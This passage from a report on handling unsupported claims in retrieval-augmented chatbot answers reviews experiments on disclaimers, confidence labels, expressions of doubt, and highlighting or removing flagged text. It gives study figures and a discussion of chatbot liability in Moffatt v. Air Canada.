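Deleting a claim can change the meaning of the others. Suppose a leaflet gives a dose for adults only, and the answer states the dose in one sentence and the age limit in the next. If the detector wrongly gives the age limit a low score and it is deleted, the edited answer recommends the adult dose to everyone. Mohri and Hashimoto's proof assumes that joining correct claims produces a correct text, but this assumption fails when a claim depends on a qualification that has been removed.

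One of their examples has a similar problem. Asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name and added that it could not tell which one the user meant. The filter removed the caveat and three of the people, leaving a short biography of Sleepy John Estes, a blues guitarist. Each remaining claim may be true, but a user who meant the football player on the original list would get the wrong person's biography, with no hint that there were others.

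Replacements and rewrites can also go wrong. In the repair study, one answer described a restaurant's ambiance as "classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements". The system replaced this with a sentence from the source about the menu being "too scattered and overwhelming". The new sentence passed the check because the source fully supports it, but it changes the subject and replaces praise with a complaint. The check rejected 773 of the 1,686 rewrites that the smaller model proposed, which suggests roughly how often an unchecked rewrite would be unsafe.

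An automatic editor can make an answer more faithful to the sources but change what the draft was meant to say. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, compares published results for two earlier editors, EFEC and RARR, which worked from the same retrieved evidence. On drafts answering search-engine questions, EFEC raised the score for support by 12.9 points and RARR by 8.0. But EFEC preserved the draft's original intent in only 16% of cases, compared with 90% for RARR. An operator who measured only support would choose EFEC, which is probably the worse editor overall.

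Correction is riskier still when the source is wrong or out of date. The model's *Loper Bright* answer came from memory and was correct. Warning about it or withholding it would at least not mislead anyone about the law, but correcting it to match the 2019 guide would make it false. One of Microsoft's examples shows a milder version of this risk. The question is about the current interest rate, and the source gives 4.5% "as of July 2024". The corrected answer is "The interest rate is 4.5%", which omits the date a reader would need to judge whether the figure is still current.

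Users can't see these changes if the application shows only the edited text. Mohri and Hashimoto's filtered biography of the journalist Michael Valpy omits his date and place of birth without marking the omission. A reader can't tell whether the system found no birth date or deleted a doubtful one, and may trust the text more than they should. A short note that the system removed a claim would help, as would a link to the original wording. Azure returns the flagged text along with the correction, so a developer could show both to warn users about the specific text that was changed.

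## General warnings that an answer may be wrong

A standing notice appears with every answer, whatever its support score. One example is "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." A triggered warning appears only when a detector flags the answer. In the earlier example of 100 answers, 20 of them unsupported, a standing notice would appear beside all 100, while the detector would trigger 24 warnings, 16 of them correct.

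Standing notices are easy to add because they need no detector or threshold and cause no delay. But they do not indicate which answers are wrong, so they can help only by prompting users to consult other information, such as their own knowledge or a second source. If a notice only makes users slightly more doubtful of every answer, they will reject more right answers along with the wrong ones.

### Rating the accuracy of true and false answers

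In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer 54 general-knowledge questions correctly and then write two false versions of each answer: a minor hallucination, which changed a detail, and a major one, which added something conspicuous. For example, the genuine answer for Napoleon's height was 5 feet 6.5 inches, the minor hallucination 5 feet 4 inches and the major one 7 feet 2 inches.

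The experiment had 419 participants in the United States. Each read 18 answers, six of each kind, and rated their accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). For 212 participants, chosen at random, every answer carried the notice "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". In the table, a correct judgement means a rating of 4 or 5 for a genuine answer and 1 or 2 for a false one.

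| Kind of answer | Average rating without notice | With notice | Correct judgements without notice | With notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 | 72.5% | 72.1% |
| Minor hallucination | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Major hallucination | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48.4% | 57.4% |

The notice made people more doubtful of false answers without significantly lowering their belief in genuine ones, but the effects were small. Nahar and colleagues report them as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains after setting aside what other factors explain. The notice's effect was 0.012 on minor hallucinations and 0.022 on major ones, compared with 0.59 for the difference between the three kinds of answer. Even with the notice, participants failed to mark 68% of the minor hallucinations as inaccurate.

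Participants could also like, dislike or share each answer before rating it. Those who saw the notice disliked more of the false answers, but the notice had no significant effect on liking or sharing. Participants shared about 12% of the false answers with or without it.

The study's design probably favoured the notice. Two-thirds of the answers were false, some absurdly so, which gave participants good reason to take the notice seriously. Participants also had to rate the accuracy of every answer, which already prompted them all to consider whether it was true.

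### Medical students who already distrusted the advice

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports an experiment in which 186 fourth-year medical students diagnosed three patient cases, each written to fit two diagnoses. After choosing one, the student read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, supporting the other and could switch. Some students, chosen at random, also saw ChatGPT's standard notice displayed prominently.

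Students switched in 15.9% of cases with the notice and 15.3% without it, an odds ratio of 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59). With a baseline of 15.3%, that interval corresponds to switching rates from about 8% to about 32%. The notice could therefore have halved or doubled the switching rate, so the word "fail" in the paper's title is too strong.

Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students trusted ChatGPT so little that a notice could hardly lower their trust further. On average, the students moved their answers 15% of the way towards the advice, half the average in an earlier review of advice-taking experiments. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so following the advice was not clearly a mistake. The experiment therefore measures how much the students used ChatGPT's advice in general, and can't show whether the notice protected them from wrong advice.

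The notice may have made some students think harder. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the notice tended to explain why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who didn't. The difference fell just short of statistical significance.

### A disclaimer, highlighting and an answer left implicit

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured reliance on wrong advice separately from reliance on right advice. They recruited 400 people online to answer two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. On the LSAT questions, about half the advice was wrong.

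One group saw the advice as GPT-4o wrote it. Each of the others saw one of three modified versions:

- The disclaimer was a closing sentence, the same every time, that told readers to verify the information and adapt it to their problem.
- Highlighting marked the words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability, in red below about 37% and in pink below about 61%.
- The implicit version argued for an answer without stating it, so readers had to work it out themselves.

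Bo and colleagues counted only cases in which the advice differed from the participant's first answer. For the jars, "following" in the table below means moving more than halfway towards the advised number, and advice is "right" if it would have improved the estimate.

| Version | LSAT: followed right advice | LSAT: followed wrong advice | Jars: followed right advice | Jars: followed wrong advice |
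|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

On the LSAT questions, people who saw the disclaimer followed less wrong advice and slightly more right advice. With highlighting or the implicit version, people followed even less wrong advice, but they also seemed to follow less right advice. On the jar task, the disclaimer reduced reliance on wrong and right advice by similar amounts, and neither change was statistically significant.

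Bo and colleagues summarise each version by dividing the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means that people followed both equally often. On the LSAT questions, the disclaimer raised the ratio from 1.17 to 1.62, the only significant improvement in the experiment (p = 0.04). But they made twelve such comparisons with plain advice, across the two tasks and several definitions of "following", so one result at that level could easily be due to chance. Each LSAT percentage is also based on about 100 decisions or fewer.

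The disclaimer told people to verify the advice, but the researchers had asked them not to consult other sources, so any benefit must have come from thinking harder about the question. Thinking harder can help with a logic puzzle, where a careful reader can find the flaw in an argument. It helps much less with a claim about a bank's fees, because nobody can work those out by reasoning.

The disclaimer may also have made people's confidence more accurate. Across all the LSAT groups, confidence rose more after people made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than after they made the right one. The disclaimer group was the only one in which confidence rose significantly less after people followed wrong advice than after they followed right advice.

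### Scepticism, checking and reliance

A June 2026 review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, helps to explain why these results differ. It separates three behaviours that studies often treat as one. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is comparing the answer with another source, which may or may not reveal the error. Reliance is whether the answer affects what the person decides.

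A notice that an answer may be wrong mainly makes users more sceptical, and its effect can shrink when they decide whether to check the answer and again when they read the source. A bank customer who reads that a credit card transaction costs 23.99% might doubt the figure but never look it up. Another might open the list of fees and misread it, as the model did. Suppose the notice makes 30% of users doubtful, half of those check, and 70% of the checks reveal the error. Only about 10% of users would then avoid the mistake because of the notice. These figures are made up, but they show how a notice could noticeably change what users believe with little effect on what they do.

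Nahar and colleagues measured something close to scepticism, while Kıyak and colleagues and Bo and colleagues measured reliance. According to the review, people using an organisation's chatbot are usually trying to finish a task, such as changing a reservation, and earlier research found that people seldom question whether a cooperative speaker is telling the truth unless something prompts them to. Nahar and colleagues prompted their participants by asking about accuracy. An ordinary chat has no such question, so a notice there has to make people start questioning answers, which is harder than helping people who already do.

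This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by giving both kinds of instruction to people who read the same answers and notices. The experiments also differ in other ways, including the participants' expertise and how obvious the errors were. Bo and colleagues' participants had a task to finish and still seemed to benefit from the disclaimer on the LSAT questions. But they had answered alone first, which gave them a reason to question advice that contradicted them, while most chatbot users ask because they don't have an answer yet.

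In a review of 18 studies, Blanchard and colleagues find that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures studied. "Mixed" is better supported than "weakest", because the disclaimer in Bo and colleagues' LSAT results did better overall than highlighting or the implicit answer, and the review does not include Nahar and colleagues' more favourable experiment. All 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined scepticism, so there is little direct evidence of the stage at which a warning loses its effect.

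According to the review, more specific information is more promising than general warnings. In one study, descriptions of where a system tended to fail helped people find its errors in three kinds of task. In another, people relied less on wrong answers when those answers cited sources, probably because the citations made checking easier. Explanations without sources increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

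General notices may also have little effect because many users already know that answers can be wrong. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all of whom used language models. Among the users, 82% already knew about hallucinations, and 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust. The researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, so awareness may be lower among the general public.

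Even extensive training may not protect people from wrong AI answers. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed fictitious patients with optional help from ChatGPT. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse than those whose suggestions did not. Since all the physicians had taken the course, the trial doesn't show how much it helped, but the result gives little reason to expect a one-sentence warning beneath a chat window to protect users much.

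### Who checks an answer

Most notices ask users to check the answer, but the experiments on notices did not record whether users did. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tracked checking directly but did not test a warning. Its 199 participants answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. They could click a nearby button to search the web, and a browser extension logged the pages they opened.

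People still accepted wrong answers. Some participants always checked and others never did, and this depended more on their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, than on the answer in front of them. If users of other systems behave similarly, any benefit from a warning would come mostly from people who sometimes check, since those who always check would do so anyway and those who never check may ignore it.

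Checking answers did not always help either. Participants who consulted another AI source tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. The researchers chose questions on which web sources conflict, so search may help more with simpler facts.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked for signs that users check answers in records of real chatbot conversations. They classified 368,644 user replies to answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these replies. This behaviour was concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five of the classified replies, users in the most questioning tenth asked for support or disputed the answer at least 71% of the time.

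When the chatbot suggested checking its answer, users were about 1.2 times as likely to ask for support, and about 1.2 times as likely to dispute the answer, relative to simply accepting it. But the suggestion may not have caused this, because a chatbot may suggest checking mainly when its answer is doubtful. The records also leave out any checking that users did elsewhere, including on the web.

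### How much harm remains after a notice

The rule for choosing between showing, warning and withholding depends on r, the share of harm from an unsupported answer that remains after a warning. Two of the experiments provide a rough substitute for r, which is the rate at which people accepted false information with the warning divided by the rate without it. Accepting false information here means rating a false answer 4 or 5 in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, and following wrong advice in Bo and colleagues' experiment.

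| Experiment | Accepted without notice | Accepted with notice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues, minor hallucinations | 50% | 46% | 0.91 |
| Nahar and colleagues, major hallucinations | 27% | 23% | 0.83 |
| Bo and colleagues, LSAT | 56% | 44% | 0.79 |
| Bo and colleagues, jars | 61% | 53% | 0.87 |

In the earlier example, a warning was worth considering only if r was below 0.9. Three of the four ratios are only slightly below that limit, and Bo and colleagues' results are uncertain enough that the true ratios could be close to 1.

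None of these ratios measures r directly, because none of the experiments measured harm. Nahar and colleagues' participants had nothing to lose by believing a false answer. Bo and colleagues recorded decisions, but their participants could earn a bonus of at most 26 cents for correct answers. They also counted a switch from one wrong LSAT answer to another as reliance on wrong advice, although the switch left the participant no worse off. Even a rough ratio can't be calculated from Kıyak and colleagues' experiment, because its advice was not clearly wrong.

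To measure r, researchers would need to know which mistakes a notice prevents as well as how many. If it mostly helps people reject obviously absurd answers, the dangerous errors may remain. Nahar and colleagues' results suggest this, since the notice was less effective against minor hallucinations. An incorrect drug dose can look like a minor change and do far more harm than the claim that Napoleon was over seven feet tall.

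The effect may also fade with repetition. Participants in Bo and colleagues' study saw the disclaimer four times, and those in Nahar and colleagues' study saw the notice 18 times, but a regular user of a workplace assistant might see the same sentence thousands of times. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore repeated warnings that are usually unnecessary. They suggest that a fixed disclaimer may work best for new or occasional users.

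### Responsibility for a chatbot's errors

An organisation might also post a notice to protect itself, but a Canadian case shows that it can be liable for what its chatbot tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, but the same answer linked to a page that ruled this out. Air Canada denied responsibility for the chatbot's information and argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on its website. The tribunal rejected both arguments, saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a legal commentary, calls the decision an incremental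 development of the law on automated tools. Blanchard and colleagues cite it as a sign that disclosing the risk of errors gives an organisation only limited protection. But the decision doesn't mention any notice that the chatbot might be wrong, and Air Canada's defence based on its contract terms failed because it never produced them. The case leaves open whether a clear warning would have made it unreasonable for Moffatt to rely on the answer.

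## Confidence labels on individual answers: an experiment with 5,151 people

A confidence label, unlike a standing notice, can vary with a detector's score and so point users to the doubtful answers. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested such labels on 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. They assigned the labels at random instead of using a detector. Participants judged answers labeled high-confidence slightly more accurate than those labeled low-confidence, whether or not the answers were correct.

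### What the participants saw

To choose the topics, Warren and colleagues first surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. For health advice, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident, compared with 59% for everyday questions. The experiment therefore used one everyday question, one calculation and one medical question, each with a right and a wrong answer.

| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer |
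|---|---|---|
| How to care for a snake plant | Water sparingly; keep in indirect sunlight or partial shade | Water every day; keep in direct sunlight |
| Acceleration of a 2 kg block pushed with a force of 4 N, without friction | 2 metres per second squared | 8 metres per second squared |
| Dose of labetalol for high blood pressure | Start at 100 mg twice a day | Start at 500 mg twice a day |

Each participant studied one screenshot of a question and answer on a phone for at least 30 seconds. Some saw only the answer. The others saw it with one of five indicators:

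- a line of text giving high or low confidence, with a "Learn more" link
- the same label in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources, with no confidence level
- source icons and a sentence of reassurance or doubt, for instance that plant experts agree or that few sources list the same instructions

Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5. The next screen showed whether the answer was right, and they rated their trust again.

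### A label moved ratings about as much as the truth did

Participants rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence indicator at 3.77 on average, and answers with a low-confidence indicator at 3.62. The same participants' ratings also averaged 3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones. An indicator that carried no information about the answer therefore made as much difference to the ratings as whether the answer was right.

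Both differences are small. A gap of 0.15 is equivalent to 15 people in 100 raising their rating by one point. On average, participants rated the wrong answers, including a starting dose five times too high, closer to "mostly accurate" (4) than to "partially accurate" (3).

Warren and colleagues found no significant interaction between confidence level and correctness, meaning no clear sign that the indicators worked differently on right and wrong answers. If the two effects simply add up, the published averages imply roughly these ratings:

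| | High-confidence indicator | Low-confidence indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 3.85 | 3.70 |
| Wrong answer | 3.69 | 3.54 |

A perfect detector would give every right answer the high label and every wrong answer the low one. The average ratings would then be 3.85 for right answers and 3.54 for wrong ones, so people would still rate wrong answers as more than partially accurate. This assumes that people would react to accurate labels as they did to a random label they saw once. With experience, they might learn to give accurate labels more weight.

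The type of indicator had little effect on trust. Before the reveal, trust was highest with text labels and lowest with percentages, but the difference was only about an eighth of a standard deviation. After the reveal, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect.

The comparison of high and low labels also left out the people who saw no indicator. The 0.15 gap therefore doesn't show how a low-confidence label compares with no label, which is what an operator who only adds warnings to flagged answers needs to know. Part of the gap may come from the high label raising ratings, in which case the warning alone has a smaller effect.

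### What the experiment could not measure

Random labels are a sound way to measure how strongly a label sways people, but they can't show how much an accurate detector would help. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) tested scores that tracked correctness. Without seeing the picture, participants read a model's answer to a question about it, along with the model's explanation, and judged whether the answer was right. They were in much the same position as a RAG user who doesn't open the passages.

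The score combined two measures: the share of visual details in the explanation that a second model could confirm in the picture, and how clearly the explanation supported the chosen answer over the alternatives. Showing the score raised the share of correct judgements by 11.1 percentage points and reduced belief in wrong answers by 15.4 points. Informative scores can therefore help, at least when the task is to judge an answer. The experiment used pictures, so the size of the benefit may differ for text.

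Warren and colleagues also measured opinions, not decisions. Participants didn't have to act on the answers, for example by watering a plant or taking a drug, so they had little reason to study the label. Its effect may therefore be larger in real use than in the experiment. Like a standing notice, a label may also change beliefs more than behavior, so the 0.15 gap can't be converted into r, the share of harm that remains after a warning.

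### What a confident error costs

Learning that the answer was wrong lowered trust by an average of 1.42 points, while learning that it was right raised trust by 0.45. Across right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence indicator and by 0.41 after a low-confidence one. The effect of the confidence level differed significantly between right and wrong answers (p = 0.02), and trust fell most after wrong answers with a high-confidence indicator.

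Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge such errors harshly because the label had raised their expectations. But high-confidence labels had also raised trust before the reveal, so the larger drop afterwards may only have cancelled that increase. The published changes in trust don't show whether people ended up trusting the chatbot less than those who had seen the same wrong answer with a low-confidence label.

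*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) gives better evidence of lasting damage, using a betting game. Participants saw 60 invented questions with a simulated system's answers and confidence scores. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned whether they were right. For one group, the system gave five wrong answers with high confidence, starting at the eleventh question.

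That group later bet about 5 cents per question and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a group that saw only well-matched scores. Its bets stayed lower even though the scores for the last 45 questions were reliable again. Five right answers with low confidence damaged trust less but still reduced earnings to 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 cents after the confident errors and 5.2 cents in the group that saw neither.

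Participants in both experiments learned the correct answers, but most chatbot users don't. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a series of reasoning questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, participants followed the wrong model 48% of the time and the right one 38%.

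An operator therefore can't count on users to notice that its labels are unreliable. Users who don't notice may keep following inaccurate labels, and those who do may discount the accurate ones too.

### Four readings of "85%"

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of a conversation about a drug's side effects. Most preferred percentages to words because numbers seemed more exact. But they disagreed about what the percentage measured, and several changed their interpretation during the interview.

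In a RAG system, the figure might be a calibrated support score like Vectara's. The table compares the interviewees' readings with a support score of 0.85.

| Reading of "85%" | How a calibrated support score differs |
|---|---|
| The answer is 85% likely to be correct | It is also a probability, but of support by the passages, not of truth |
| 85% of the answer is correct | It estimates whether any claim is unsupported, not how many are |
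| 85% of the answer comes from the cited source | It also compares the answer with the source, but gives a chance and not a share |
| The system has already verified the answer | A detector has checked it, but about 15 in 100 answers with this score still contain something unsupported |

If 100 answers of ten claims each all score 0.85, the score means that about 85 of them contain no unsupported claims and about 15 contain at least one. Someone who reads the score as the share of claims that are correct would instead expect about 150 wrong claims, or one or two in a typical answer.

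The most dangerous mistake is probably to read the figure as proof that someone checked the answer. One interviewee took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", and concluded that there was no need to check again. That person would skip the check on all 100 answers, including the 15 that need it. Even the first reading, the most natural one, fails if the source is outdated, like the 2019 guide to the *Chevron* rule.

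These misunderstandings are reasonable because some systems, including claim-by-claim judges and Azure's detector, report shares. Without an explanation on the label, users can't tell which kind of number they are seeing.

A label would therefore have to state what the detector compared, what the number counts and what remains unchecked. One possible wording is: "An automatic check compared this answer with the documents below. About 15 in 100 answers with this score contain something the documents do not support. The documents themselves may be wrong or out of date." Nobody has tested this wording, and many users may not read three sentences. An operator without labelled answers of its own should leave out the 15 in 100 figure.

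The choice between "high" and "low" needs the same care. Warren and colleagues used 85% as their high-confidence figure, but in the earlier example, answers with a calibrated support score between 0.80 and 0.94 needed a warning. An operator who labelled those answers "high confidence" would reassure users who ought to check them. The interviewees' standards varied with the subject, and one wanted 100% for a question about health.

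### "I'm not sure, but": doubt in the wording of the answer

Doubt can also appear in the answer itself. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong, and everyone could search the web. In two groups, a random half of the answers opened with an expression of doubt. The wording was first-person for one group, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and impersonal for the other, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

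| Group | Agreed with the AI answer | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain AI answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person doubt on half | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal doubt on half | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person wording differed significantly from plain answers, and it did so on both measures. The results for the impersonal wording went in the same direction, and the two wordings did not differ significantly from each other on either measure. First-person doubt also lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, so a company might be tempted to choose the weaker, impersonal wording.

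Unlike Warren and colleagues, Kim and colleagues recorded decisions. Their exploratory analysis also separates right AI answers from wrong ones, which allows a rough comparison of showing answers, adding warnings and withholding answers. The group that saw no AI answers represents withholding.

| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
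| Plain answer | 33.0% | 88.5% |
| Answer with first-person doubt | 52.0% | 89.2% |
| Answer with impersonal doubt | 48.0% | 83.1% |
| No AI answer | 64.7% | 77.9% |

Because these were yes-or-no questions, people who answered incorrectly after seeing a wrong AI answer had accepted it. Participants accepted 67% of wrong answers that had no expression of doubt and 48% of those with first-person expressions of doubt, a ratio of 0.72. This is better than the 0.79 to 0.91 for standing notices and close to the 0.7 used for r in the earlier cost example.

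Withholding protected people better still when the AI was wrong, but left them worse off when it was right. If p is the chance that an answer is wrong, withholding produces more correct decisions than first-person doubt when

64.7p + 77.9(1 − p) > 52.0p + 89.2(1 − p),

which works out to p above about 0.47. An operator whose flags are right 20% of the time would do better to warn, and one whose flags are right 81% of the time would do better to withhold. With the impersonal wording, either the plain answer or no answer would do at least as well at every value of p.

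These limits are rough because they rest on four right and four wrong AI answers and count every mistaken decision as equally bad. Withholding looks good partly because people could search the web instead. In the group without AI answers, 93% said they had relied on their own web search, and the group took less time per question than people who saw plain AI answers (1.6 minutes against 2.1). An employee asking about an internal document may not have that alternative.

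Kim and colleagues' results show no sign that marking some answers as doubtful made people trust the unmarked ones more. In the impersonal group, people accepted about 67% of the unmarked wrong answers, the same as in the group that never saw doubt. In the first-person group, they accepted only 56%. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people interpret plain statements as confident ones, so marking some answers could in principle make the rest look safer.

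A number may work less well than words. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Participants who saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, displayed as a bar, agreed with the AI 65.7% of the time, compared with 67.4% for those who saw no score. They answered 61.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 65.7% for those who saw no score. Neither difference was significant, but the score did make people less confident in their own final answers.

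The experiment doesn't fairly compare numbers with words, because the score was the model's own estimate, which is often overconfident. If wrong answers got high scores, people had no reason to reject them. The experiment does show that an unreliable score can unsettle users without improving their decisions.

### Whether doubt makes people open the source

An expression of doubt is most useful if it leads people to read the passages. Sohn, Hong and Park tested whether it does, with only six participants, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (2025). Each participant answered quiz questions with help from a chatbot whose citations either supported its answer or were unrelated to it. Participants opened the citation 70% of the time when the answer included "I'm not sure", and 30% of the time when it didn't. After opening a citation, they adopted 58% of answers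 when it supported the answer and 16% when it was unrelated.

Six people are too few to establish the size of the effect. The published figures also imply that when participants didn't open the citation, they adopted nearly every answer with an unrelated citation but only about 62% of those with a matching one. This is odd, because people who haven't opened a citation shouldn't be able to respond so differently to the two kinds.

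The much larger experiment by Kim and colleagues found that expressing doubt had no significant effect on whether people clicked the links in an answer. First-person doubt did lead people to report relying on their own web search more often, 34% of the time compared with 23% for unmarked answers. Sohn and colleagues did not allow outside searches, so opening the citation was the only way to check, which may explain part of the difference between the two experiments' results. Some people also checked without clicking. One of Kim and colleagues' participants assumed that an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it.

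## Highlighting doubtful text or hiding it: a direct comparison

When a detector finds a doubtful claim, the system can highlight it and let the user judge, or hide it. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared the two directly. Its 148 participants, all IBM employees, trusted the system more when it removed false claims or made them vague than when it highlighted them. The experiment used human labels instead of a detector, so the results assume perfect detection.

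### One sentence in five forms

Do and Geyer took eight ChatGPT-written biographies of little-known people from an existing dataset. Each came with a list of the short facts it contained, which human annotators had labelled correct or incorrect. The average biography had 154 words and 34 facts, of which about 15 (43%) were wrong.

Each participant saw biographies in only one of five forms. Bold type stands for coloured highlighting here.

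| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Unmarked | He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950 |
| False text highlighted in orange | He studied architecture **before moving to Paris in 1950** |
| Correct text highlighted in blue | **He studied architecture** before moving to Paris in 1950 |
| False text removed | He studied architecture [..] |
| False text made vague | He studied architecture before moving to another country in the 1950s |

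Most of the six people Do and Geyer interviewed beforehand wanted to know when something was missing, so removed text left a visible gap. For the vague version, a language model rewrote each false fact less precisely, and the researchers corrected the results by hand. A live system would have no one to make those corrections. A vague claim can also still be false. Changing "Paris" to "another country" doesn't fix the error if the man never left his home country.

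Participants imagined they were journalists writing about the person in each biography. Each participant read four biographies and could open the person's Wikipedia article, which the researchers told them to treat as accurate. After each biography, they judged whether a statement about the person was correct and rated the answer's quality. At the end, they rated their trust in the system.

### Higher trust and better judgements

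| Form | Trust in the system (1 to 5) | Perceived correctness (1 to 5) | Perceived completeness (1 to 5) | Statements judged correctly | Opened the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 3.22 | 3.15 | 3.45 | 78% | 58% |
| False text highlighted | 3.23 | 2.78 | 3.39 | 66% | 37% |
| Correct text highlighted | 3.31 | 3.17 | 3.61 | 78% | 60% |
| False text removed | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.07 | 86% | 59% |
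| False text made vague | 3.87 | 3.78 | 3.43 | 90% | 56% |

Removal and vagueness each scored significantly higher than the other three forms on both trust and perceived correctness. Partial eta squared was 0.14 for trust (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.24) and 0.20 for perceived correctness (0.09 to 0.30). These effects were much larger than those of the standing notices in Nahar and colleagues' experiment.

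The forms did not differ significantly in perceived completeness, coherence, relevance or conciseness. Do and Geyer suggest that people who knew nothing about the subject could not tell what was missing. Someone reading a summary of their own project might mind the gaps more.

The extra trust was deserved, because the text that remained was correct. It is less clear whether this trust led to better decisions. The only decisions in the experiment were judgements about single statements, with no real consequences. The form had an effect of 0.12 (0.02 to 0.20) on these judgements. Both ways of hiding text did significantly better than orange highlighting, but neither did significantly better than the unmarked answer.

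The task also favoured hiding. Participants judged statements taken from the original biographies, and hiding removed the false ones and left the correct ones. A participant could therefore get every judgement right by checking whether the statement was still in the answer.

The orange highlighting was an equally reliable guide, so that group's 66% is surprising. The group also opened the Wikipedia article least often, although that difference was not significant. Perhaps people found it hard to use highlighting that covered so much of the text, or assumed that it made their own checking unnecessary. The group had only 29 people making four judgements each, so chance may explain part of the result.

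### A detector that misses a fifth of the unsupported claims

Suppose a real detector replaces the human labels, and it flags 80% of the unsupported claims and 10% of the supported ones. In the average biography, it would remove about 12 of the 15 false claims and 2 of the 19 correct ones. The reader would get about 20 claims, 3 of them false.

That is far better than 15 false claims in 34. But a reader who trusts the edited text more will also trust the three remaining errors more. Highlighting would leave the same three errors unmarked, although the 12 errors highlighted in orange might warn the reader that this generator is often wrong.

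Most RAG answers contain a smaller share of errors than these biographies. The table shows results for the same detector on 1,000 claims at two base rates of error.

| | 43% of claims unsupported | 5% of claims unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims flagged | 347 of 434 | 40 of 50 |
| Supported claims flagged | 57 of 566 | 95 of 950 |
| Share of flagged claims that are supported | 14% | 70% |
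| Share of unflagged claims that are unsupported | 15% | 1.2% |

At the lower rate, hiding every flagged claim removes more than two sound claims for each unsupported one. Most of the claims flagged by Mulakkayala and colleagues' judge also had no marked errors. The high error rate in Do and Geyer's biographies therefore makes hiding look better than it would in a system that is usually right.

Detectors also misjudge where an error begins and ends. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) tested a prompted GPT-5-mini on 10,066 spans that annotators had marked as unsupported. The detector found at least part of 75% of them, and labelling mistakes accounted for 64% of the apparent misses. When its spans were too long, they had 23 extra words on average, and when they were too short, they left out 31. An overlong highlight takes some of the reader's attention, but an overlong deletion can remove a whole sound sentence.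 A deletion that is too short leaves part of the error in the text.

### A preference for colour on every phrase

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), a companion study that Do and Geyer also worked on, recommends showing doubtful text in colour. In each of its two experiments, 104 IBM employees saw a question, a source text and an answer containing deliberate errors. The first used a question about Beyoncé's films, and the second used a medical or human-resources question.

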